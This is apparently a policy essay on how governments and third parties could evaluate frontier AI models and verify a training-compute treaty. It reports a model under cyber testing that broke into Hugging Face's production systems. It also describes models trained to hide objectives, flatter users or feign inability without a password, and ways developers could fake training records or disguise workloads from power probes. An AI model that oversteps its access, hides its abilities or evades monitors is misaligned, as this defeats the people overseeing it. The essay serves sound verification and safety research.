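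The two articles disagree about what AI evaluators lack. The Fortune article argues that the talent already exists outside the AI companies, but that no system requires and rewards evaluators' work. The Washington Examiner article argues that the science of measuring AI is underdeveloped and needs investment and people. Both are partly right. An audit firm can already check whether a company followed its own safety policy. Working out whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen is harder, and the methods need frequent revision because models improve. The Fortune article also accepts that most safety expertise is still inside the companies, much as knowledge of nuclear weapons is inside the weapon states.

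Evaluators also need secure places to work. In the summer of 2026, a system that used OpenAI's models during a test of cyber abilities found a security loophole and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to the test, according to Tech Policy Press. A laboratory that has AI agents attack computer networks needs containment, just as one that handles nerve agents does. In October, AISI described changes to the security of its own evaluations and acknowledged that work remained.

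### When two institutes test the same model

The government institutes have their own network, which started in November 2024 with ten members and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested an openly available model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three topics: academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a given text. The institutes found that even with the same model and topics, small differences in method could change the results, as could techniques for making the model run more efficiently.

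Later American tests indicate how large such effects can be. CAISI found that some models' scores on mathematics competitions were 5–10% lower without particular instructions for laying out the answer. CAISI also tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on a public test of fixing software faults, probably because it uses different instructions, tools and token limits. A chemist would call these differences in sample preparation. They don't mean that an evaluator has been careless, but if two institutes reported scores of 70% and 77% for the same model, a developer could use the difference to dismiss both.

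In July 2026 the British and American institutes, without the rest of the network, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they could have run more if they had waited a few days for the weights.

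ExploitBench tests how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 security flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored 32% and 24%. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack required 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had 100 million tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the best American models did so in six or seven.

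Ten attempts are not many. If a model succeeds one time in ten on average, the chance that ten attempts all fail is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The institutes could easily have seen no successes and concluded that the model could not complete the attack. The simulated network also had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so a success there does not mean the model could break into a well-defended company.

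The two institutes published a single, joint set of figures. This makes the findings more credible than a single institute's, but it is a weaker check than the OPCW's practice of having two laboratories independently analyse portions of the same sample. Even the same institute can get different results. Earlier that month, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, against 24% in the joint test. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion, since the leading American models scored far higher, but it could matter if a treaty set a limit at 23%.

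### Testing a Chinese model without permission

The earlier measurement comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, dated 8 July 2026. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and published its weights. CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. Because CAISI did not use Z.ai's service, it didn't need the company's consent, and Z.ai could not see the questions or substitute a better-behaved version.

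CAISI still had to show that it was running the model properly. It used a compressed version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to offer that version to its customers. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two well-known tests, one of science and one of mathematics, to check that neither the compression nor a set-up error had weakened the model. The published scores served the same purpose as the control chemicals in the OPCW's graded tests.

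The comparison models from Anthropic and OpenAI ran through the companies' own services, with their filters off for the tests of ability. CAISI reported these average scores:

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
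| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | No | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| Attacking browser software (ExploitBench) | Yes | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test but 36 points behind on the private one. A model can do well on a public test because its training data included the answers, which is a good reason for a verifier to write its own questions. The larger gap doesn't prove that this happened with GLM-5.2, because the two tests require different skills and the private one was harder for every model. But GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse on the private test than Claude Opus 4.6, which undermined Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability lay between those of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

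To combine the tests into a single measure, CAISI used a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, chosen so that they best explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. On CAISI's scale,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A model whose ability is 400 points higher has ten times the odds, or a 91% chance. Because each question has its own difficulty, evaluators can compare models that took different tests, although an estimate from one test is much less certain than one from fifteen. By this measure, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier. In a separate calculation for cyber abilities, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

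In CAISI's tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese models. These results understate what a determined user could get from it, because anyone with the weights can alter them to remove the refusals, and CAISI did not test an altered version.

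The American government has an interest in showing that Chinese models are weaker or more dangerous, but some of CAISI's findings favour Z.ai. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at its release and found that none of the publicly known tricks for hijacking an AI agent worked on it. A Chinese or Brazilian laboratory could also download the same weights and repeat the public tests. Open weights are better than a split sample for repeating tests, because every copy is identical and they can't run out. But only CAISI can repeat its private tests, so other countries have to trust those results or write their own tests.

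CAISI could not determine from the weights whether Z.ai had a stronger, unreleased model. The method also will not work if the company keeps its next model closed.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes

The company that makes a closed model often decides who examines it. In September 2026 President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord, but did not explain how his administration would monitor it. By early December the companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for standards on controlling AI and for reviews by their boards.

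An outside auditor is better than none, but a company that can choose its auditor may prefer a less thorough one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the lack of anyone to audit the auditors a giant loophole in the accord. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) similarly argued that careless auditors will undercut careful ones unless there are rules. Both writers come from firms that audit technology companies, and strict accreditation would help established firms keep out newcomers. Their argument is still sound, because a thorough audit costs more and is more likely to displease the customer who pays for it.

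The OPCW avoids this by choosing the laboratories itself, keeping its choice secret and grading them regularly on samples with known contents. AI evaluators have no comparable system. In July 2026 NIST, the American standards institute and CAISI's parent, started a programme in which developers volunteer models for tests on unseen data in a closed environment, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). But the programme grades models rather than evaluators, and its first tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

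Public money reduces an evaluator's dependence on companies but exposes it to politics. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked officials at the US centre to report to it informally, and critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. The centre had already stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began to ask why. In October a partner company, Scale AI, published a test of chemistry risks it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other evaluators can use the test, but the public can't learn from it how any model performed on the government's own tests.

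AISI has continued to publish unwelcome results. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is fairly good evidence that AISI can criticise a company it depends on for access. But it has close links to the industry and the government. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI could hardly find people with this experience elsewhere, just as the IAEA had to borrow bomb designers from Los Alamos.

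### A clearinghouse for evaluators

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington, proposed that the US government set up a clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and oversee them directly (*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, 2026). AI companies that opted in would pay it a fee. When one of them needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign the auditor rather than let the company choose.

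The best part of the proposal is that the clearinghouse assigns the auditors. An auditor that had embarrassed a company could still be assigned work, even with the same company, so it would have less reason to soften its findings. The fee would also support new auditors that cannot yet win customers. The federation prefers private auditors under public oversight to a purely governmental inspector, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

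That reasoning also weakens the case for the clearinghouse, because a president who can pressure an agency that tests models can also pressure one that assigns auditors. Congress could give the clearinghouse a board with fixed terms, but the same court decisions might limit the protection those terms provide.

The opt-in fee is another weakness. A company that expects a bad result can stay out, and the largest payers would gain influence because they could threaten to withdraw their funding. Large customers or insurers could make membership worthwhile by refusing to deal with unaudited companies. A legal requirement to take part would be more reliable, and lawmakers in California already want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

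Impartial assignment also achieves little if there are only a few competent auditors or if the audit covers the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than people. A company could point to its certificate after an accident even if the auditor had never examined the model that caused it. Auditors also need access to a company's internal records, and accreditation alone would not oblige the company to provide it.

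Other proposals would change who runs the scheme. Another article in Tech Policy Press suggests that an independent non-profit should administer a common fund for assessors, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would admit only assessors with a record of finding weaknesses in models and good security of their own. This arrangement would be more independent of the White House, but it would still need companies to contribute. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* separately proposes a national laboratory that the government would fund but that could compete with industry for staff more easily than an ordinary government office can. Such a laboratory would suit the hardest tests better than a rota of auditors, because its staff could spend years on the same methods.

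All of these plans are American. A clearinghouse in Washington might satisfy American customers, but it could not send an auditor into a Chinese company, and the Chinese government would have little reason to accept its findings about American companies.

### What governments asked for

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published that day. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21.

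The leaders asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people who have "sufficient access to assess risks". They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of ability.

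The first request describes much of what an evaluator needs, but leaves open who decides which evaluators are qualified and how much access is sufficient. The third is cautious, since the leaders only asked states to explore an institution and did not specify its budget, staff or any right to enter a data centre. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. According to Stanciuc, the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, had not signed, nor had Britain, France, Japan or India.

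Britain, France and Japan did sign the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, adopted on 9 November. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of testing methods and results. If they do this, smaller institutes could compare their work with AISI's at little cost. The developers also promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which lets them keep control over access. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed, and the declaration commits no one to creating the international institution that the September statement asked states to explore.

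## A laboratory for an AI verifier that has no frontier model

Suppose governments went further than they did in the autumn of 2026 and created an international body to verify an AI agreement. The body has a laboratory but no frontier model. The agreement bars developers from using more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train a model, and from releasing a model that fails an agreed danger test, for example by solving too many tasks that involve breaking into computer networks.

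The table lists what the laboratory would need for each duty. "Exists" means people already use something for real work, though not necessarily to verify treaties. "Prototype" means researchers have tried it on a small scale, and "proposed" means it has been described but not tried.

| | Training limit | Danger test |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Training code, data and saved copies of the model (exists); power readings (prototype) | The model's weights and its answers (exists) |
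| Instrument | A secure cluster that reruns parts of the training, and probes on power cables (prototype) | Computers that run the model and grade its answers (exists) |
| Reference standard | Recordings of known work on the same chips (prototype) | Models with planted properties (prototype) |
| Place of analysis | A sealed room at the developer's site (proposed) | The same room (proposed), or chips that run only agreed software (prototype) |
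| Chain of custody | Digital fingerprints of the records (exists) | Fingerprints that match the tested model with the released one (proposed) |
| Report | Total calculations, with the uncertainty and any failed reruns (proposed) | Pass, fail or inconclusive, with the test conditions (proposed) |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 tools for monitoring and controlling AI hardware, ranging from those governments could use today to speculative ones. The tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. A tamper-proof counter inside every chip would make the first duty much easier to verify, but Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to get them into enough data centres. A laboratory built before then would have to work from outside the chip.

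### Why counting chips is not enough

Inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think this could begin immediately if governments allowed access.

Suppose the inspectors find 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips at one site. Each can do about 989 trillion calculations a second, so in 90 days at full speed the site could do

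20,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶

calculations. This is over the limit, but chips do not reach full speed in practice, partly because they spend time waiting for data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put the rate at anywhere from below 1% of the maximum to around 90%. At 40% the site would have done 6.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is legal. At 90% it would have done 1.4 × 10²⁶, which is not.

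A developer could exploit this uncertainty. Suppose it declares a single run of 6.2 × 10²⁵ calculations that kept the whole site busy for 90 days, which implies a rate of 40%. If its engineers had reached 50%, the run would have finished in 72 days, leaving 18 days for secret training, enough for another 1.5 × 10²⁵ calculations. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume a high rate and make the developer account for the time left over. This works only if the verifier knows that the declared run took place as described.

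### Rerunning 300 segments

During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights along with whatever else they would need to resume from that point. Before the verifier asks to see any of them, the developer commits to its records by running each checkpoint, the training code and the data through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string called a hash. The developer gives the verifier the hashes and keeps the files. Each hash serves as a fingerprint, because changing one number in the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file.

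The verifier then picks 300 segments at random, a segment being the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints. For each one, it loads the first checkpoint onto a secure cluster, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the second checkpoint. If 1% of the segments are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If each segment is one hundred-thousandth of the run, the 300 reruns use 0.3% of the run's compute. For the 90-day run above, a cluster of 256 H100s at 40% utilization would finish the reruns in about three weeks. At $30,000 a chip, a price that Baker and colleagues use, the chips would cost about $8 million, a fraction of what the OPCW paid for its new centre. These small requirements are the best argument that a verifier can check frontier training without being able to train a frontier model itself.

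The verifier is less likely to catch a developer that falsifies less. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, 300 reruns have a 26% chance of finding one. To get back to 95%, the verifier would need about 3,000 reruns, or 3% of the run's compute.

A developer may need to falsify only one segment to cheat. Suppose it trains honestly up to checkpoint 50,000, secretly continues for a month at another site, and records the result as checkpoint 50,001. Every other segment would pass, and a random sample of 300 segments out of 100,000 has only a 0.3% chance of including the false one. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. A month of training recorded as one segment should produce such a jump.

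To run those tests, the verifier needs access to all 100,000 checkpoints. If each is 10 terabytes, which is plausible for a model with a trillion weights, they would take up a million terabytes in total. The developer could reduce storage by saving only every hundredth checkpoint and recreating the others on request, but the reruns would then take much more computation. The developer would have to replay about 50 segments, on average, to reach each checkpoint the verifier picked, or about 15% of the run for all 300.

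The calculation also assumes that a rerun gives the same result as the original. Chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and using a different kind of chip for the rerun makes the differences larger. The developer can force its chips to work in a fixed order, which slows them somewhat, or the verifier can tolerate small differences. In some experiments, the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. Even if the verifier recognised a false segment only 80% of the time, its chance of catching at least one would still be 91%, down from 95%.

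It is harder to be sure that nobody can fake a segment that passes. A cheat could choose the starting weights or the order of the data so that the training appears to lead to a model prepared in advance. To prevent this, the verifier can insist on random starting weights and a random data order, and can check that each checkpoint has memorised the data most recently used in training. The data order can't be random when the model generates its own data during training, as often happens in reinforcement learning. A cheat could also hide an instruction in the training code that copies in finished weights. Baker and colleagues list possible defences against all these tricks, but researchers have tested few of the defences, and only in limited experiments.

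Even a perfect rerun tests only the run the developer declared, so it provides no evidence about a second run the developer kept secret.

### Reading the power supply

Inspectors could detect secret training on chips they know about by measuring the electricity the chips use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Training repeats the same step, and the power drops briefly when the chip updates the model's weights. Inference, which means running a finished model, has no such update. Using 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, they trained software to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

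The chip also reports its own power use, but through software that the operator controls. A cheating operator could play back old readings while it trained something else. To fool an outside probe, it has to change the work itself. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The detection software caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even without earlier examples of the disguise being tested. In the fourth, the operator slips small updates to part of the model into long stretches of inference. Depending on the model, the software caught this 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time with an extra rule that checks for the drop in power.

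In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) gave the software only recordings of declared work and had it flag anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating. In the test, the software caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. As recently as April, Ansari had written that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

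That rate is for one chip, so a site with 20,000 chips would have about 55,000 false alarms a day. A large training run needs many chips at once, so the verifier could ignore an alarm unless hundreds of chips raised it together. This should work if false alarms are independent, but a software update across the whole site might set off thousands at once. The rate is also very uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm.

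The recordings of declared work are the reference standard, and a developer could corrupt them. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of calibration recordings made the software miss all the training that ran alongside inference. Testing the alarm by openly training a model would not have exposed the problem, because the software still caught ordinary training. Leaving a kind of declared work out of the recordings usually set off constant alarms, which any verifier would notice. The verifier should therefore control the chips' software while it makes the recordings, or make them on its own chips.

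Each study used one chip and fairly small models, so neither establishes that the method works on a frontier run spread over thousands of chips. The probes also identify the kind of work a chip is doing but not the model involved. If a developer declared that it was training one model on certain chips but secretly trained another, the readings might look much the same. The probes would be most useful on chips that the developer says it uses only for inference.

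A single meter for the whole building would be much cheaper than thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models such a meter. Training steps produce a regular rhythm in the total power that inference does not. But electrical equipment that filtered out fluctuations near that frequency would remove the signal.

Meters are less useful for finding undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A small data centre's electricity use resembles that of a hospital or a cold-storage warehouse, and an operator can avoid the grid by generating its own power. The verifier would have to find hidden sites by tracking chips from the factory, or through whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

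### Testing the model that people will use

For the second duty, the laboratory has to load the weights without the commercial filters, run the model on the agreed tasks and grade the answers. Government institutes already do most of this. But when failing a test prevents a release, the developer has a reason to submit a weaker model than the one it plans to sell.

The laboratory could also hash the weights it tested, and inspectors could later compare that hash with hashes from randomly chosen servers that run the released model. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and developers often update or compress their models, so the agreement would need a rule on which changes require a new test.

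Scher and Thiergart discuss Confidential Computing, a feature of some recent chips. The chip runs only a program that both sides have approved, so the verifier does not see the weights and the developer does not see the questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has used a version of it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues warn that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, so a government could probably do it too. Until the chips are more secure, the verifier would be safer using computers that it supplies and guards itself.

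The report also has to allow for chance. Suppose the test has 200 tasks, and the limit is an average success rate of 20%. For a model exactly at the limit, the standard error of the score is

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

A score between about 14% and 26% would therefore leave doubt about whether the model was above or below the limit. The laboratory should be able to report such a result as inconclusive and set more tasks. Its report should also record how long the model was allowed to work on each task, since more time might turn a pass into a fail.

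### Models with planted secrets

If an evaluator finds nothing dangerous, the model may be safe or the evaluator may have missed something. An AI verifier could measure how often evaluators miss things by adapting the OPCW's graded tests to use models in which it has planted a known property.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind. Developers often train a model using a second program, called a reward model, that scores its answers. The researchers taught a model about errors in such scoring programs and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit other errors that its training had never rewarded. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the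 model questions as a customer would, did not. The trial was very small, with one model and four teams, but it suggests that an evaluator's access can matter as much as its skill.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering its user or being secretly loyal to a country, and does not admit to it when asked directly. Models that had learned the behaviour from made-up documents were easier to investigate than models that had learned it from examples of it. The organisers of a graded test should therefore vary how they plant the behaviours, or they will reward evaluators who are good at uncovering behaviours planted in only one way.

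Organisers of a graded test also need to check that the planted property is there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes such a check on 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour more than half the time when given prompts meant to trigger it, and at a rate clearly more than 20 percentage points above that of an ordinary model. Only seven passed. If organisers had used the other six in a graded test, they might have marked an evaluator down for failing to find a behaviour that the model hardly showed.

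A test could otherwise follow the OPCW's format. Each evaluator would receive three models under coded names. One would have the planted property, one would be the same model without it, and the third would have a harmless quirk that any competent evaluator should find. The OPCW's deadline and its rules on documentation and false positives could stay the same. Each round would need new models, since AuditBench is public and evaluators could learn its answers.

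Because the agreement's danger test measures ability, some rounds should include a model with a hidden ability, which need not be dangerous. The organisers could invent a puzzle language, teach a model to solve puzzles in it, and then train the model to fail unless the prompt contains a password. An evaluator who concluded that the model could not solve the puzzles would have missed the ability.

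The organisers could do all this with small, openly available models and a modest number of chips. But a frontier model might be much better at hiding an ability, so a good grade would be weaker evidence about the models that matter most.

### A sealed room at the developer's site

For both duties, the laboratory has to handle weights that companies and governments would like to steal. Sending copies to several outside laboratories would increase the risk of theft. Putting the laboratory at the developer's site, as the IAEA did at Rokkasho, would be safer.

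Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides could share control. The verifier would supply, guard and operate the computers in an inner room. The developer would control the space around it, where its staff could search people on their way out, block radio signals and limit what information left. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte. If only one-kilobyte reports could leave the room, it would take a billion of them to carry out the weights. A limit on volume does not protect everything, because a single sentence could give away a valuable training method. The two sides would also have to agree on what a report may contain, as they do with an information barrier.

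A laboratory working on site depends on the developer for electricity and cooling, so the developer could cause a failure at a convenient moment. The agreement could require the laboratory to repeat any interrupted test and report each interruption. The verifier also loses the benefit of split samples, but it could partly make up for this by having a second team from a different country bring its own equipment and repeat some of the work in the same room.

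### Six proposals and the people they need

Proposals for verifying AI agreements differ greatly in the staff and equipment they would need. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties for *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an article from Uppsala University. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution about ten times as often as bilateral treaties did. For AI, the article recommends combining a monitoring network, on-site inspections and automatic triggers for challenge inspections.

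The most demanding plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Coalition Technical Body under a council initially made up of the United States and China.

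| Proposal | Staff | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Krawec | A few researchers for a public database; a central authority for compulsory hardware inventories | Software that collects public information; itemised lists of chips, servers and cooling systems |
| Lowy Institute | Researchers from Australian agencies, universities and companies | Measuring instruments in working data centres |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors who visit data centres and count chips | Cameras at first, and later a data centre that all sides trust |
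| Baker and colleagues | Engineers, interviewers and national intelligence agencies | Up to one sensor per chip, and small trusted clusters |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | A permanent inspectorate modelled on the OPCW | A network that collects data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing |
| Scher and colleagues | A technical body with seven divisions, and American and Chinese inspectors at training sites | Cameras, sensors and reruns at declared sites |

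Krawec's database would be the easiest to build. The IAEA has a similar one. Software updates it twice a day, and analysts each spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries. An AI version could collect patents, company announcements and shipping records for chips. It might point to an undeclared data centre, but it could not verify compliance with either duty.

The training limit strongly affects how many inspectors a verifier needs. Scher and colleagues would ban any run above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the limit in the example here and less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. They estimate that 16 H100s could reach that limit in about two years, so they want to monitor every larger cluster. Reaching 10²⁶ in the same time would take 1,600 H100s, so a verifier enforcing that limit could ignore far more sites, provided that nobody linked small clusters together.

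Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear power stations, which each have two resident inspectors, as a precedent for constant supervision. If a verifier put two inspectors at each of the estimated 335 to 1,325 large data centres, it would need 670 to 2,650 inspectors, whereas the OPCW has about 100. The real number might be lower because some of those data centres have few AI chips, but inspecting smaller sites could raise it.

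The verifier would also have to compete with AI companies for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior frontier AI engineers at $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred engineers at the bottom of that range would cost $50 million a year in salaries alone. The verifier would need the most expensive engineers for the reruns and for designing danger tests, but counting chips and checking seals take less specialised training. Britain's institute has built up its technical staff on a government budget, so some good people will evidently work for less than the companies pay.

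Under the MIRI draft, the whole council must agree to a challenge inspection, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. This is a serious flaw in a treaty meant mainly to restrain those two countries. The triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would avoid the veto, because unusual computing activity would start an inspection without an accusation from any government. But the triggers would have to be very reliable, because the MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and a few false alarms a month would use them up.

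The draft also requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments. Each could then check the other's compliance for itself, which would probably make both more willing to join. But a French or Canadian developer would be giving its secrets to the governments of its strongest competitors.

The Lowy Institute's argument for verifiers from countries without frontier companies is a partial answer. It draws on the nuclear test ban, for which Australia hosts 21 monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. Australia also has 160 data centres and 90 more in development, and the article proposes that the government support voluntary trials of verification equipment at these sites. Such trials would be an inexpensive way to find out whether a probe that works on one chip also works on thousands. They would also give engineers from a country without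 a frontier model experience otherwise available only at an AI company.

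## Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear and chemical laboratories analyse physical samples, whereas an AI verifier would mostly analyse software. This difference would make some of the verifier's duties much harder and leave others almost unchanged.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors sample | Uranium, plutonium and dust | Soil, water, blood and fragments of munitions | A model's answers or its weights |
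| What a sample reveals | Which isotopes it contains, and sometimes when somebody processed them | Which chemicals it contains, and sometimes how somebody made them | What the model did under particular test conditions |
| Whether the sample is dangerous | Radioactive, but far too small for a bomb | Sometimes poisonous, but tiny | Answers are mostly harmless; the weights are the complete system |
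| Who has the expertise | Many countries for materials, a few for weapons | Defence and university laboratories in many countries | Mainly a few companies |
| How long methods last | Often decades | Often decades, with additions for new agents | Months to a few years |

### A sample that is the whole system

The IAEA can learn a lot from a milligram of plutonium, but no similarly small sample of a model is as informative. To run a model on its own machines, a laboratory needs all the weights, and even the rerun check on a declared training run requires complete checkpoints.

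A thief could use a stolen copy almost at once. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips could hold a one-terabyte model with a trillion weights, though a thief would probably use two standard servers with eight chips each. At $30,000 a chip, those 16 chips would cost $480,000, compared with $600 million for the 20,000 chips at the training site in the earlier example.

The theft would also be hard to notice. Nuclear accounting can detect stolen plutonium because it is missing from the store, but copying a model's weights leaves the developer's file unchanged, so there is no shortfall to find. If the thief publishes the copy, nobody can recall it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025),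 a review of earlier work, adds that such releases could undermine controls on chips.

The closest nuclear counterpart to model weights is a bomb design. Somebody could have copied Libya's drawings without leaving a gap in any inventory. But a bomb design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to get, while running model weights takes only chips and electricity.

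*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that although the finished model is intangible, developing it takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy, which inspectors can see. This argument works for a limit on training, but testing whether a model is dangerous requires the finished weights. The verifier can reduce the risk of the weights being stolen by testing them at the developer's site, but it would lose some of the independence that the IAEA gets from having its own laboratory.

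### What a failed test proves

Arms control has often relied on physical properties that are the same whoever measures them, such as the decay rate of plutonium-241. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the American national laboratory PNNL, describe an example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Trained experts could check such measurements independently against objective standards. Fujimoto and Benz write that AI has no comparable method for detecting harm in advance.

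A model's score depends on the prompts, tools and time that an evaluator gives it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities is a claim about one test set-up unless it describes how the evaluator tried to bring those abilities out. It cites the evaluation group Apollo Research, which observed that models often fail a task when given only a plain question, then succeed with better prompting and tools.

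Training a model further after it has been tested can also change the result. Enriching uranium from 4% to 60% takes centrifuges, which inspectors can look for, but someone with a model's weights may be able to add an ability or remove its refusals with a modest number of ordinary AI chips.

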